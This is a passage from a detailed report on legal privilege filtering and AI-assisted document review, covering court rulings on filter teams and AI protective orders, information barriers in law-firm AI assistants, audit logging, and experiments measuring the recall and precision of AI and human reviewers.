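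For the most demanding cases, he proposed an "intensive disclosure regime". Under this regime, according to New Law Journal's *Disclosure recommendations for data-heavy cases*, the prosecution would give the court full details of any search technology it planned to use, the defence would identify the issues for trial, and the judge would hold a hearing about four weeks later. In July 2026 the government accepted 35 of the 45 recommendations, including legislation on AI in disclosure, as reported in Police Professional's *Home Office backs AI-assisted disclosure reforms to reduce police bureaucracy* (2026). The SFO also plans to make technology-assisted review a routine part of its work, according to the summary of its 2026–27 business plan in Mondaq's *Eye On Economic Crime*.

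An early hearing would let the defence object before the prosecution has spent years on a faulty search. But a description of the technology may not be enough to reveal a fault. In the G4S case, the SFO had given the defence its search terms before the first Crown Court hearing. The terms looked reasonable, and the fault still took about two years to emerge.

A judge could also order a test with known privileged emails, like the planted ones suggested earlier for civil reviews. The suspect's lawyers could identify 20 by date and recipient, and the technical team could check whether the search had moved them all to quarantine. If any were missing, the team would learn of a problem like the punctuation fault within hours, without any investigator reading the emails.

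### American filter teams

US filter teams keep more of the decision inside the government. Typically, government lawyers outside the investigation examine potentially privileged documents and pass those they judge not to be privileged to the prosecutors. The privilege holder can object to their decisions only if it learns about them. American courts disagree about how far this is acceptable, and two appeal decisions show which details they consider important.

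In the Fourth Circuit case *In re Search Warrant Issued June 13, 2019*, federal agents were investigating a lawyer at a Baltimore law firm over his work for one client, and seized about 52,000 of his emails. Of these, 99.8% were not to or from that client and did not mention the client's surname. Some were about other people whom the same prosecutors' office was investigating or prosecuting.

A magistrate judge had approved the filter procedure before the search, without hearing from the firm. The filter team included agents and paralegals as well as lawyers. The team could send documents it considered non-privileged to the prosecutors before the firm or a judge had seen them.

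The Fourth Circuit stopped the filter team's review. It held that judges must decide disputed claims of privilege and that the magistrate judge should not have handed that task to the prosecutors' own department. It also objected that she had approved the procedure without knowing what agents would seize, and that the procedure let non-lawyers clear documents as not privileged. The court required the magistrate judge or a special master to carry out the review instead.

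The Eleventh Circuit reached a different result in *In re Sealed Search Warrant* (2021), which involved a search of a group of companies' offices. The lower court had changed the procedure so that the privilege holders examined the documents first and listed those they considered privileged. The filter team could dispute a claim, but the investigators would receive the document only if the holders agreed or a court rejected the claim. The holders still argued that no government lawyer should read the documents they had claimed were privileged. The Eleventh Circuit refused to stop the review, largely because the holders could examine the documents first.

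| | SFO procedure in *McKenzie* | Fourth Circuit case | Eleventh Circuit case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sort | SFO technical staff, using search terms | Government filter team | Privilege holders |
| Decision on a possibly privileged document | Independent lawyer | Filter team could clear it | Holders' agreement or a court ruling |
| Holder sees documents before release | Not required | Not for documents the team cleared | Yes |
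| Result | Lawful | Review stopped | Review allowed |

The order of events matters because the privilege holder can object only to mistakes it knows about. If a filter team wrongly clears an email, the holder may learn of it only when prosecutors use it. The Sixth Circuit warned of this in a 2006 case on grand jury subpoenas. It cited the prosecution of Manuel Noriega, the former ruler of Panama, in which a filter team had given investigators recordings of his conversations with his lawyers.

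Letting the holder go first also has drawbacks. The holder has an incentive to claim privilege over too many documents and to work slowly, and the filter team then has to dispute each doubtful claim. Having a judge review everything is slow as well. At the 40 to 70 documents an hour that McQuillen and McCann estimate, one person would need about 740 to 1,300 hours to read 52,000 emails. A court might reasonably let the holder review everything first and have a judge read only the documents still in dispute.

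The disagreement continued into 2026. In February, a magistrate judge in Virginia, which is in the Fourth Circuit, refused to let a government filter team search devices the FBI had seized from a *Washington Post* reporter and said the court would search them itself. That dispute was mainly about journalistic sources, but it raised the same question of whether the government should sort material it may not be entitled to use. *United States v. Heppner*, from the same month, was about whether a defendant's exchanges with an AI chatbot were privileged at all.

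There does not seem to be a well-documented case of an American filter team using AI to decide which documents are privileged, but courts often seal search warrant files, so it may happen without the public knowing. The Fourth Circuit has objected to paralegals clearing documents for prosecutors. A similar objection would apply to a team that let AI clear them, because no lawyer would have reviewed the documents.

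### Correcting the filter's mistakes

Keeping investigators away from privileged documents also prevents them from correcting the filter's mistakes. If the filter lets a privileged email through, the first person able to notice may be the investigator who was not supposed to read it. She can stop reading, report the email and leave the case, but she will still know the legal advice it contained. The privilege holder is much better placed to catch such mistakes if it sees the documents, or at least a list of them, before the investigators do.

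The opposite mistake, when the filter withholds an ordinary business email, is harder to notice. The investigators don't know what they are missing, and the privilege holder may be happy for the email to stay withheld. The email could be evidence of a crime or could help someone accused of one.

Case teams can also overlook documents that have been released from quarantine. In the G4S case, HMCPSI found that the case team had overlooked the release of more than 4,000 documents and realised this only in December 2022, a month before the trial was due to start. The inspectors blamed poor oversight of the case, not the privilege system. That seems fair, but people are less likely to notice that documents are missing if they have never seen them. The technical team could have sent regular counts of the files in quarantine, those the lawyers had cleared and those the investigators had opened,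 without revealing anything privileged.

HMCPSI considered the SFO's quarantine process sound but found that it caused delays, because the technical team that controlled it was short-staffed and also had to support every other case. It recommended that the SFO review the arrangement by October 2024 and consider an alternative.

HMCPSI's other example, a fraud case involving the Balli group of companies, suggests that the defence can help correct privilege decisions without investigators seeing the privileged material. The companies' auditors had given the SFO about 2.5 million documents, and several parties claimed privilege over them. Three years before bringing charges, the SFO drew up a special protocol with advice from a senior barrister. The defence supplied search terms for privileged material. As the privilege lawyers made their decisions, the SFO sent lists of those decisions to the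 defence, which could object and ultimately go to the High Court. The defence made no significant challenge, and the inspectors thought the work on privilege had helped the prosecution succeed.

The defence in that case could correct mistakes while there was still time, but it had little reason to point out documents that the filter had wrongly withheld. The investigators could help with those by telling the privilege lawyer, for example, that someone with a legal qualification had moved to the sales department, so many of his emails were probably not legal advice. She could then recheck the documents she had withheld because of his name. Only the information she sends back needs strict control, since even her reasons for withholding an email might reveal the advice in it.

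Privileged documents that the filter never flagged are harder to find. In the earlier example, the search left 1,000 of them among 950,000 documents, so a random sample could easily contain none. Before the investigators opened anything, an independent lawyer could instead read messages sent just after meetings with lawyers and ask the holder about the nicknames people used. The technical team could then run the search again with any terms she added.

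## Restrictions on which AI tools and users may see case documents

A law firm can decide which lawyers and technicians may open the sales director's email. But if the firm uses AI to classify the email, it often sends the text to a model that another company runs. That company may store the text, train future models on it or let its own staff read it. In 2026 several American judges addressed these risks in protective orders, which limit who may see or use the documents exchanged in a case. Firms also have to control their own AI tools, which can carry information between lawyers who are supposed to know nothing about each other's clients.

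### Which tools the courts allow

Archie Morgan had no lawyer when he sued his former employer, V2X, for discrimination. He seemed to have put some of the company's confidential documents into an AI tool, and V2X wanted to know which tool. Morgan argued that naming it would reveal his legal strategy, but he didn't explain how. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026), Dominguez Braswell, a magistrate judge in Colorado, gave him ten days to name it.

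The judge also added a clause to the protective order that bars anyone from putting confidential material into an AI tool unless its provider is "contractually prohibited" from "storing or using inputs to train or improve its model". The contract must also prohibit the provider from passing the material to third parties, unless the service depends on doing so, and must let the user remove or delete it on request. Morgan had proposed requiring a "secure, closed-circuit environment", but the judge thought this dealt with unauthorised access and largely missed the risks particular to AI platforms.

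Her clause could be read to forbid all storage or only storage for training. The second reading fits better with the right to deletion, since a provider that stored nothing would have nothing to delete.

Five days earlier, Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas had gone further in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc.* People living within three miles of a chemical plant had sued the companies that owned and ran it over its emissions. The protective order already confined confidential documents to "closed" AI tools, which are secure, don't train on the data for other uses, and let users delete it. Mitchell extended this restriction to everything produced in discovery.

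The residents may therefore post a non-confidential memo on a website but may not paste it into an open chatbot. They argued that the chatbot could do no more harm than the website. Mitchell replied that open AI tools could make documents available on a new scale, and that nobody could effectively retrieve data once a tool had learned from it. She also feared that without the restriction, companies would produce fewer documents or redact them heavily.

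Her point about retrieval is strongest for a privileged email that a company produces by mistake. It is weaker for a memo that anyone may lawfully publish, but nobody knows on the day of production which documents were produced by mistake. Her argument also assumes that the provider trains on what users submit, which depends on the product and its settings. The companies offered no expert affidavit on the risk. The residents never directly answered the retrieval argument or estimated what the restriction would cost them.

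Other judges may not follow her. Two of the companies were subject to European data protection law, and all were in an industry that the US government treats as critical infrastructure. In *A New eDiscovery Frontier*, Favro expects courts to decide case by case whether such a broad restriction is justified.

### Who has to show that a tool complies

Most of these orders make the party that wants to use a tool responsible for checking it, but they differ on how much opposing parties learn in advance.

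| Order | Documents covered | Tools allowed | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Morgan* | Confidential | Provider's contract bars training and most disclosure, and allows deletion | Keep written proof of the contract terms |
| *Jeffries* | All discovery material | Closed tools | Give notice and let opponents object |
| Later Colorado ruling | Confidential | Tools that block training and disclosure and allow deletion | Check each new tool against these criteria |
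| *Air-Evac v. Aetna* | Designated as protected | Platforms open only to lawyers on the case, or business tools that don't train on, keep or disclose the data | No advance notice or certificate |

Under the amended *Jeffries* order, a party must give written notice before using any AI tool on discovery material, according to Law360's *Judge Amends Protective Order On Use Of AI Tools* (2026). Opponents can therefore object before any documents are exposed to the tool. In *Morgan*, a party only has to keep its documentation, so V2X might not see it until a dispute arises.

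National Law Review's *Court Evaluates AI-Related Provisions in Discovery Protective Orders* describes the later Colorado ruling. The defendants wanted each new tool to require their consent and a formal amendment to the order. The magistrate judge refused because competent lawyers could check a tool against fixed criteria themselves. The judge also distinguished between a party's own documents, which it may choose to put at risk, and its opponent's.

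Some protective orders go further and bar any AI tool if someone who hasn't explicitly agreed to be covered by the order retains rights to the data. Law360's *4 Emerging Approaches to AI Protective Order Language* calls this requirement potentially difficult to satisfy. It would give the court a clearer promise from the AI provider, but a large provider may be unwilling to review and accept a separate order for every lawsuit.

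A firm that keeps only its contract with the provider can show what the provider promised, but not what its system did or whether it deleted anything. The firm would have better evidence if it also kept a record of the tool's settings on the day of the upload and the provider's confirmation of each deletion.

Older protective orders may restrict AI without mentioning it. Texas Lawyers' Insurance Exchange's *Don't Let AI Violate the Court's Protective Order* (2026) warns that a court may treat uploading documents to an AI tool as disclosure to a third party. Dominguez Braswell thought the original order in *Morgan* arguably covered AI. English courts had not yet addressed the question when Mondaq's *What Is The Role Of Gen AI In Litigation* discussed her ruling.

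These restrictions burden some parties more than others. Dominguez Braswell acknowledged that hers would rule out using most, if not all, free and cheap tools on confidential documents, and that people without lawyers probably could not afford the alternatives. She strongly cautioned both sides against marking too much as confidential. If the manufacturer marked every page "confidential", a customer without a lawyer might have to read the whole production without AI while the manufacturer's lawyers used it.

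### Why a lawyer's direction matters

The choice of tool can also affect whether a client's own documents stay private. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, considered about 31 documents recording exchanges between Bradley Heppner, a company executive, and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Prosecutors had accused Heppner of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, he used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence and later shared them with his lawyers.

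The FBI seized the documents when it searched Heppner's home. His lawyers claimed privilege, and prosecutors agreed to keep the documents separate and not inspect them until the dispute was over. This was easier than filtering a whole laptop because his lawyers could identify the disputed documents. Prosecutors could also argue about privilege without reading the documents, since the dispute was mainly about how he had created them.

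Judge Rakoff ruled that Heppner's exchanges with Claude weren't privileged, because Claude isn't a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' conversations and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Heppner's lawyers also hadn't told him to use Claude. If they had, Rakoff wrote, Claude "might arguably" have functioned like a professional acting as the lawyers' agent, and privilege can cover communications with such an agent.

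The manufacturer would be in a stronger position if its lawyers chose the review tool, gave it instructions and had a contract that kept the documents confidential. But the phrase "might arguably" leaves the question undecided. Mondaq's *SDNY Addresses Privilege And Work Product Implications* points out that a confidentiality clause doesn't by itself make a communication privileged.

Rakoff also wrote that Heppner had waived any privilege in information from his lawyers by sharing it with Claude. If the sales director pasted the company lawyer's advice into his personal chatbot account, the customers could cite Rakoff to argue that the privilege was waived. The manufacturer could reply that the privilege belongs to the company and that a sales director has no authority to waive it.

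On 10 February 2026, the same day Rakoff announced his decision, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer without a lawyer, and the company demanded everything about her use of AI in the case. Patti refused mainly because the company had asked too late, but he also held that the work product doctrine protected the material. He reasoned that AI programs are "tools, not persons", and that a litigant waives the protection only by disclosing material to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one.

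Akin's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) describes an emerging split over whether using public AI waives work product protection, but the split is narrower than it sounds. Rakoff denied protection because Heppner's lawyers had neither prepared nor requested the documents, and because the documents didn't reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time, so he didn't need to decide whether using Claude waived protection. Warner was representing herself in a civil case, where the federal rules protect material that a party prepares for litigation.

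The judges disagree about privacy. Dominguez Braswell thought people could reasonably expect some confidentiality from an AI tool, much as they do from email, even if they know a company stores their conversations. Rakoff thought Heppner could have no such expectation. Dominguez Braswell expressly followed *Warner* on work product, although Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* (2026) presents *Morgan* as leaving questions of waiver aside.

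### Two clients at the same firm

Suppose the manufacturer and a competitor both want to buy the same supplier and hire the same law firm. Professional rules sometimes allow this if both clients give informed consent and the firm keeps the teams apart. The manufacturer's lawyers save a memo recording the most it will pay, $240 million. The firm sets up an information barrier, a set of access restrictions that stops the competitor's lawyers from opening the manufacturer's files.

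The firm also has an AI assistant that answers questions using the firm's stored documents. The software splits each document into short passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the results in an index. When a lawyer asks a question, the software finds the passages closest in meaning to the question and gives them to a language model, which generates an answer.

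If one of the competitor's lawyers asks what the supplier is worth, the memo may be among the closest matches to her question, so the software has to check her permissions before giving the passage to the model. If it checks them only when she clicks on the source, she can't open the memo, but she will already have read the figure in the answer. Instructing the model to keep the figure secret is a much weaker safeguard because models don't always follow instructions.

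The software also has to check her current permissions. Suppose it copies the firm's access lists into the index every night, and the firm discovers the conflict and sets up the barrier at 10 a.m. Until that night's update, the assistant could still use the manufacturer's files to answer the competitor's lawyers. Even a message that the software has hidden three results could reveal that another client is interested in the supplier.

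Information can also cross the barrier even if no one retrieves the memo. The manufacturer's lawyers might save a useful prompt in a shared library without noticing that it mentions the $240 million limit. The software might store an answer it gave one team and reuse it when the other team asks the same question. Firms can prevent both problems by storing prompts and answers under the same restrictions as the client's documents.

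Learning across matters is harder to control. If the firm trains a model on the manufacturer's documents, it can't attach an access list to what the model learned from the memo. ABA Formal Opinion 512 warns that a tool that learns from its users can leak information this way even if only one firm's lawyers use it. One possible remedy is in the *Jeffries* order, which bars using confidential material to train any tool "except one used exclusively in this action" and requires the parties to destroy the material used for training when the case ends.

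A strict ban on sharing also prevents the firm from using lessons from one client's case to help its other clients. For example, the manufacturer's lawyers might learn that their privilege prompt misses pasted advice. Someone who knows the manufacturer's case could rewrite the lesson without names or facts, and another lawyer could check it before it enters the shared library.

The firm can test its barrier by adding an invented code name to the manufacturer's file, then asking the assistant about it from a test account with the competitor team's permissions. The tester should also ask for summaries and comparisons, because a filter that blocks a direct search may fail on a broader request.

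### What the provider keeps and who can read it

An information barrier inside the firm doesn't control what the AI provider's staff can see. A provider may keep prompts for a limited time to investigate misuse and let staff read those that its software flags. Documents from a fraud or harassment case may be especially likely to trigger a flag, because they can describe the conduct the provider is looking for.

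Morgan's proposal would have kept confidential material out of any service whose terms allowed "internal human-in-the-loop review". Favro also recommends that closed tools prevent such review. Dominguez Braswell's clause restricts disclosure to third parties but doesn't mention the provider's employees. Lawyers working under a clause like this would therefore need to ask the provider whether staff can read prompts, who approves access and whether the provider records it.

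Duane Morris' *Protecting AI Work Product Without Blocking Expert Discovery* (2026) also points out that a provider can promise not to train on data and still keep it. Anything the provider keeps could leak in a security breach, and a court could order the provider to produce it. Dominguez Braswell thought AI material was very unlikely to reach an adversary "absent some legal process to compel it", but that exception matters in litigation.

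Even a tool that allows deletion can leave copies behind. Suppose the manufacturer produces the sales director's email by mistake and asks for it back. The customers' lawyers may already have used AI to summarise it and add it to a timeline. Deleting the original won't remove its legal advice from the index, the summary, the timeline or the record of prompts. Favro reports that the protective order in *In re ByHeart*, a 2026 case about infant formula, required AI tools to have controls for deleting protected material and blocking access to it. To use such controls properly, lawyers need a record of everything the AI derived from each document.

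### Checking the AI's decisions later

The rules that protect clients can also make the AI's work harder to check. Two years after the review, a judge might ask why the AI labelled a sales director's email "not responsive". If the provider kept no records and has withdrawn the model, and the firm deleted its prompts, nobody can reproduce the decision. Even with the same model and prompt, a second run might produce a different label.

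Opponents may have no right to see the records even if the records are kept. The *Air-Evac* order, which the parties agreed to in November 2026, treats prompts, outputs, logs and tool settings as work product. According to Duane Morris, the court can still order disclosure for good cause, and the parties must still make the expert witness disclosures required by the federal rules. But an opponent may struggle to show good cause without the logs. The LinkedIn plaintiffs faced a similar problem over error rates.

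National Law Review's *An Expert's AI History Is Not an Open Book* describes a Nevada case in which a magistrate judge ordered an expert witness to hand over his entire 40-page ChatGPT history. In September 2026 the district court protected his prompts and drafts but required him to disclose ChatGPT's case summaries, which he had consulted in forming his opinions. His opponents could then check the summaries for invented citations.

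That ruling depended on the rules for expert witnesses, which don't cover ordinary document reviewers, but its distinction between prompts and results would also be useful in document review.

A firm can require the provider to delete everything and still have records for an audit if the firm keeps its own log. It can divide the log so that each person sees only the parts they need.

| Record | Who could see it | What they could check |
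|---|---|---|
| Document number, time, model version, prompt version, label and any human change | Opponents and outside auditors | Whether the approved tool handled every document, and how often people changed its labels |
| Who searched, what the software retrieved and which attempts it blocked | Firm staff outside both client teams | Whether the information barrier worked |
| Document text, full prompts and the AI's reasons | A neutral lawyer bound by the protective order | Whether the labels were right |

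The AI's reasons should be kept with the restricted material because they may quote the document. The software should create the log automatically, and the people whose work it records shouldn't be able to edit it.

Suppose the log shows that the AI labelled 60,000 of the manufacturer's 300,000 documents under the first version of the prompt and the rest under the second. The customers can tell from the version numbers, without reading the documents or either prompt, that nobody reran the first group. A neutral lawyer could then take 400 documents at random from those the first version had rejected, apply the second version on the firm's own system, and read any whose labels changed. If 20 of the 400 were responsive, about 5% of the rejected documents in that group would probably need a different label. She could report that figure without revealing the documents' contents.

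The rerun wouldn't find responsive documents that both versions missed, so she would also need to read the rest of the sample. The log should also list the 700,000 documents that the manufacturer's search terms removed before the AI received the remaining documents.

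## What experiments show about AI reviewers and human checkers

Records let a lawyer check an AI's labels after a review, while experiments can suggest beforehand how accurate the AI is likely to be and whether people will catch its mistakes. In the most detailed recent trial, a language model sorted documents for responsiveness about as well as a team of reviewers and in far less time, though the accuracy comparison depends heavily on whose labels count as correct. There is much less evidence on privilege, and most experiments on people working with AI involve legal tasks other than document review.

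### Early trials of keywords and TAR

In David Blair and M. E. Maron's 1985 experiment, practitioners' keyword searches found about 20% of the responsive documents, far fewer than the practitioners believed. The experiment tested searching, so it doesn't show how well people judge the documents they read. It also used one old system, and search terms may do better now. But it is still easy to overestimate how much a keyword search has found, because people see only the documents that match.

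The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later organised the TREC Legal Track, in which teams searched the same collection for the same topics. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) gives results from 2009 for a collection of 569,034 emails. On the topics it discusses, only 0.3% to 1.5% of the emails were responsive, or about 3,400 emails for a typical topic. The results ranged from 67.3% precision with 86.5% recall to 88.4% precision with 69.2% recall, which is impressive for such rare documents.

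In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery* (2011), the same two researchers used the 2009 data to argue only that TAR "can be" more effective and efficient than people reading everything. Good results from some teams don't show how well an ordinary law firm would do with similar software. The comparison relied on human assessors to decide which emails were responsive, and careful people often disagree about that.

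### When reviewers disagree

Cormack and Grossman measure agreement by overlap, the number of documents both reviewers mark responsive divided by the number marked responsive by at least one. If two reviewers each mark 100 documents and have 50 in common, their overlap is 50 ÷ 150, or 33%. In the earlier studies they cite, the overlap between professional reviewers ranged from about 16% to 35%. A state archivist who coded the same documents twice agreed with himself more often, with an overlap of 60% to 81% depending on the category.

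This disagreement limits how well any AI can score. If the archivist marked the same number of documents each time, an AI that copied his first set of answers exactly would have a recall of only 75% to 89% against his second set. If it copied one professional reviewer and was graded by another who marked the same number of documents, an overlap of 35% would give it a recall of about 52%.

Low recall in a trial may mean that the AI overlooked documents, or that the expert interpreted the request more broadly than the person who wrote the prompt. Lawyers can reduce the second problem by having the expert and the prompt writer code a few dozen documents separately and discuss their disagreements before the review starts. A different expert should then grade the review so that the test remains independent.

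### A language model against a team of 24

In a 2026 test, the law firm Redgrave compared Relativity aiR with the team of 24 reviewers whose own check had wrongly suggested 100% recall. Keeling explains in *Results Are In* that the firm deliberately chose a difficult task. The documents came from a public archive on the opioid industry, but discussing opioid sales wasn't enough to make a document responsive. It had to show compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard for federal requirements.

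An expert then coded a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the AI's answers, and marked 73 responsive. The published percentages imply these counts within his sample:

| | AI | Reviewers using continuous learning |
|---|---|---|
| Documents marked responsive | 224 | 120 |
| Expert agreed | 64 | 47 |
| Responsive documents missed | 9 | 26 |
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
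| Hours of work on the whole collection | 18 | 1,123 |

The AI saved a lot of time, but partly by leaving reading for later. If it marked the same share of the whole collection responsive, that would be about 10,000 documents. Reading them all at McQuillen and McCann's estimated rate of 40 to 70 documents an hour would add roughly 140 to 250 hours, and the total would still be far below 1,123 hours.

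Several of the participants had a commercial interest in the subject. Keeling is a co-managing partner of Redgrave, and Relativity, which sells the AI tool, published his account on its website. Cimplifi supplied the 24 reviewers and also sells AI-assisted reviews, though its *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) describes the company as a neutral participant. The reviewers didn't know they were in a study, which strengthens the test because they had no special reason to work more carefully than usual.

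Cormack and Grossman reanalysed Redgrave's data and argue that the headline comparison was unfair. In the conventional review, a document counted as responsive only if the software selected it and a reviewer then agreed. In the AI review, the software's decision was enough. They calculated each method's recall under both rules:

| Who decides | AI | Continuous learning |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 88% | 97% |
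| Software, then a reviewer who must agree | 59.5% | 64% |

The 97% doesn't show that the older software is better. The software had sent 34,409 of the 45,004 documents to reviewers, so letting it decide alone would apparently have meant producing about three-quarters of the collection, whereas the AI marked less than a quarter of the sample responsive. When a reviewer also had to agree, the two methods differed by only about three of the expert's 73 documents, which could easily be chance.

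Their best evidence against the AI's apparent advantage comes from another version of continuous learning, which they trained on 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions and which roughly matched the AI's results. Converting the documents into numbers took less than an hour, and the method then ran in eight seconds on ordinary hardware. They have an interest too, since they developed this method. They also ran it after the original study ended, although they excluded the expert's sample from the training documents.

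They also point out that the press has covered the opioid litigation heavily. A language model may have learned about the companies and events from its training data, an advantage it wouldn't have with the manufacturer's internal emails. Redgrave kept its prompts confidential, so other researchers can't test them on less famous documents.

### What a required human check did to recall

Cormack and Grossman's figures also suggest that requiring human approval of every document the AI marked responsive would have reduced recall from 88% to 59.5%, because the reviewers had rejected about 20 of the 64 responsive documents the AI found. They had also rejected some documents that the expert considered irrelevant, so the producing party might still prefer this arrangement.

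A rule like this lets people correct only one kind of mistake. They can remove documents that the AI wrongly marked responsive, but they never see those it wrongly rejected. The customers suing the manufacturer would receive fewer of the documents they asked for, even though a person had read everything in the production.

The calculation is limited because the reviewers coded the documents without seeing the AI's labels. If they had seen each label and the passage it was based on, they might have kept more of the 20 documents, but they might have accepted more of the AI's mistakes.

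### Smaller trials and vendors' own figures

*Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, compared Relativity aiR with human coding of 1,600 documents from a company's earlier legal matter. The published article gives 83.9% recall and 84.7% precision, while a draft gave 89% and 85%. The company and a vendor helped choose the documents. Precision was higher than in the Redgrave test, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the AI did better, because precision tends to rise when responsive documents are more common.

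In June 2026, the vendor DecoverAI ran nine models through its own review software on 100 documents, 27 of which were responsive, according to ComplexDiscovery's *On a 100-document responsiveness test, model price did not predict accuracy*. One model had 96% recall but marked 58 documents responsive, more than half of them wrongly. Because the test had only 27 responsive documents, that model's true recall could be as low as about 81%. DecoverAI published neither the documents nor its method for deciding the correct labels, so nobody else can check the results.

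Syllo, another vendor, claimed average estimated recall of 97.8% and precision of 79.7% over ten reviews. It also reported more than four reviews with estimated recall of 100%. These may have been excellent reviews, but the Redgrave team had also estimated its own recall at 100% when it checked its work.

| Trial | Documents | Who set the correct labels | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
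| Redgrave | 45,004, tested on a sample of 1,000 | One expert | 88% | 29% |
| Keeling and colleagues | 1,600 | Human reviewers | 84% | 85% |
| DecoverAI's best-scoring model | 100 | DecoverAI | 85% | 88% |
| Syllo | Ten reviews | Vendor's own estimate | 98% | 80% |

These numbers suggest that current models can reach the 70% to 80% recall that courts have generally treated as defensible, though they can't be ranked against each other because the collections and the standards differed. Lawyers still need to test the model on their own documents.

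### Less evidence on privilege

Privilege is harder to test because privileged documents are usually rare and lawyers keep them secret. ComplexDiscovery reports that Percipient, a legal services company, had ten model variants code 78 documents for responsiveness and privilege and draft a privilege log. Experienced lawyers graded the results, and nine of the ten variants scored within eight points of each other. Percipient didn't publish separate recall or precision for privilege, so a model could have missed several privileged documents and still scored well overall.

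Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) is a lawyer's account of using Relativity's privilege tool on about 500,000 documents in an antitrust case. A lawyer at the firm spent almost two weeks identifying which lawyers, firms and outsiders were on the client's side, since sharing advice with an opponent can destroy privilege. The tool then flagged documents broadly, and people had to check many of its decisions. The author estimates that the tool saved 75% of the cost of having contract lawyers read everything, but gives no recall figure.

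The author made little use of the AI's written reasons and found its categories more useful for deciding what to check. One category contained documents with legal jargon but no apparent lawyer. If the manufacturer used this tool, the sales director's email with pasted advice might be put in that category. A lawyer could then read the whole category, even if the AI had judged most of the documents in it not privileged.

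*To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) describes a public test on a different kind of privilege, the deliberative process privilege, which protects US government agencies' internal discussions before they make a decision. The two University of Amsterdam researchers used 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House documents. Earlier researchers had labelled 29% of the sentences as deliberative. Larooij and Graus tried several prompts on a small model that a government could run on its own computers, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an inexpensive commercial model from Google.

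| Model and prompt | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, simple question | 46% | 71% |
| Small model, step-by-step questions and difficult examples | 80% | 54% |
| Gemini, simple question | 81% | 55% |
| Gemini, step-by-step questions and difficult examples | 76% | 56% |

The longer prompt greatly improved the small model's recall but slightly reduced Gemini's. A firm that changes models therefore can't assume that a prompt it tested on the old model will work as well on the new one.

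Both models also missed about a fifth of the deliberative sentences, even with their best prompts. Sinha and colleagues' AI had similar recall, 74%, on synthetic legal documents. Lawyer-client privilege may be even harder to identify, because it often depends on who sent an email and why. Larooij and Graus's models classified each sentence without that context. However, both models were small or inexpensive, and a more capable one might do better.

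### Students reviewing default judgments

A recent experiment on people working with AI in law concerns default judgments, which a court may enter when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. The Los Angeles Superior Court sends its staff as many as 30,000 requests for these judgments in debt cases each year. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, estimate that staff lawyers spend an average of four minutes on each request. They audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment and found that 4% had major defects that should have prevented the judgment.

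The researchers built an assistant using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to check each case against seven legal requirements, such as whether the company had sued in time. For each part of a requirement, the assistant recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied", explained why and cited passages in the case files. The software first extracted the passages, checked that they appeared in the files, and then generated the recommendation.

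The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant. Both groups used the same checklist and case files, which averaged about 55 pages. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Research assistants had independently coded each case three times, and the researchers treated the majority answer as correct.

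With the assistant, students' average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, a relative improvement of 6.0%. They were also 25.9% faster on the average requirement, saving about 13 seconds. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, gave the relative improvement in accuracy as 5.6%.

| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
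|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Judgment requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The assistant helped most when students had to search many pages for a date, an amount or an address. Once it cited a page, they could check the fact quickly. Checking whether an email mentions a competitor's prices is a similar task. Checking a "not responsive" label is less similar, because no single passage can show that an email contains nothing relevant.

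### When the assistant was wrong

The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that students without the assistant had judged correctly. Researchers call this tendency to follow a machine too readily automation bias. It occurred across the requirements but affected few cases on each. The students gained more from correct recommendations than they lost from wrong ones.

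Students with the assistant were only about one percentage point more accurate on average than the assistant alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. The students also rejected some of its correct recommendations, which cancelled out part of the benefit of catching its mistakes. On whether the judgment matched the complaint, the assistant was more accurate without the students.

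Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how often the students caught defects, because most requirements were satisfied. The published rates imply that students alone found about 67 of 89 defects, and students with the assistant about 75. About three-quarters of that net gain came from comparing the requested judgment with the complaint. On the debtor's address, students with the assistant found about 12 of 19 defects, one fewer than students without it. The researchers warn that these numbers are too small for firm conclusions.

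Clearing a privileged email is like missing a defect. If the manufacturer tested an AI privilege assistant and reported only that reviewers were 94% accurate, those reviewers could still have missed most of the privileged emails. The manufacturer should also report how many privileged emails they caught.

The time limit may also have affected the results. If a student ran out of time, the website marked the remaining requirements as satisfied, so slower students may have missed some defects they would have caught with a few more minutes. Students without the assistant were slower on average.

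### Highlights, summaries and reasons

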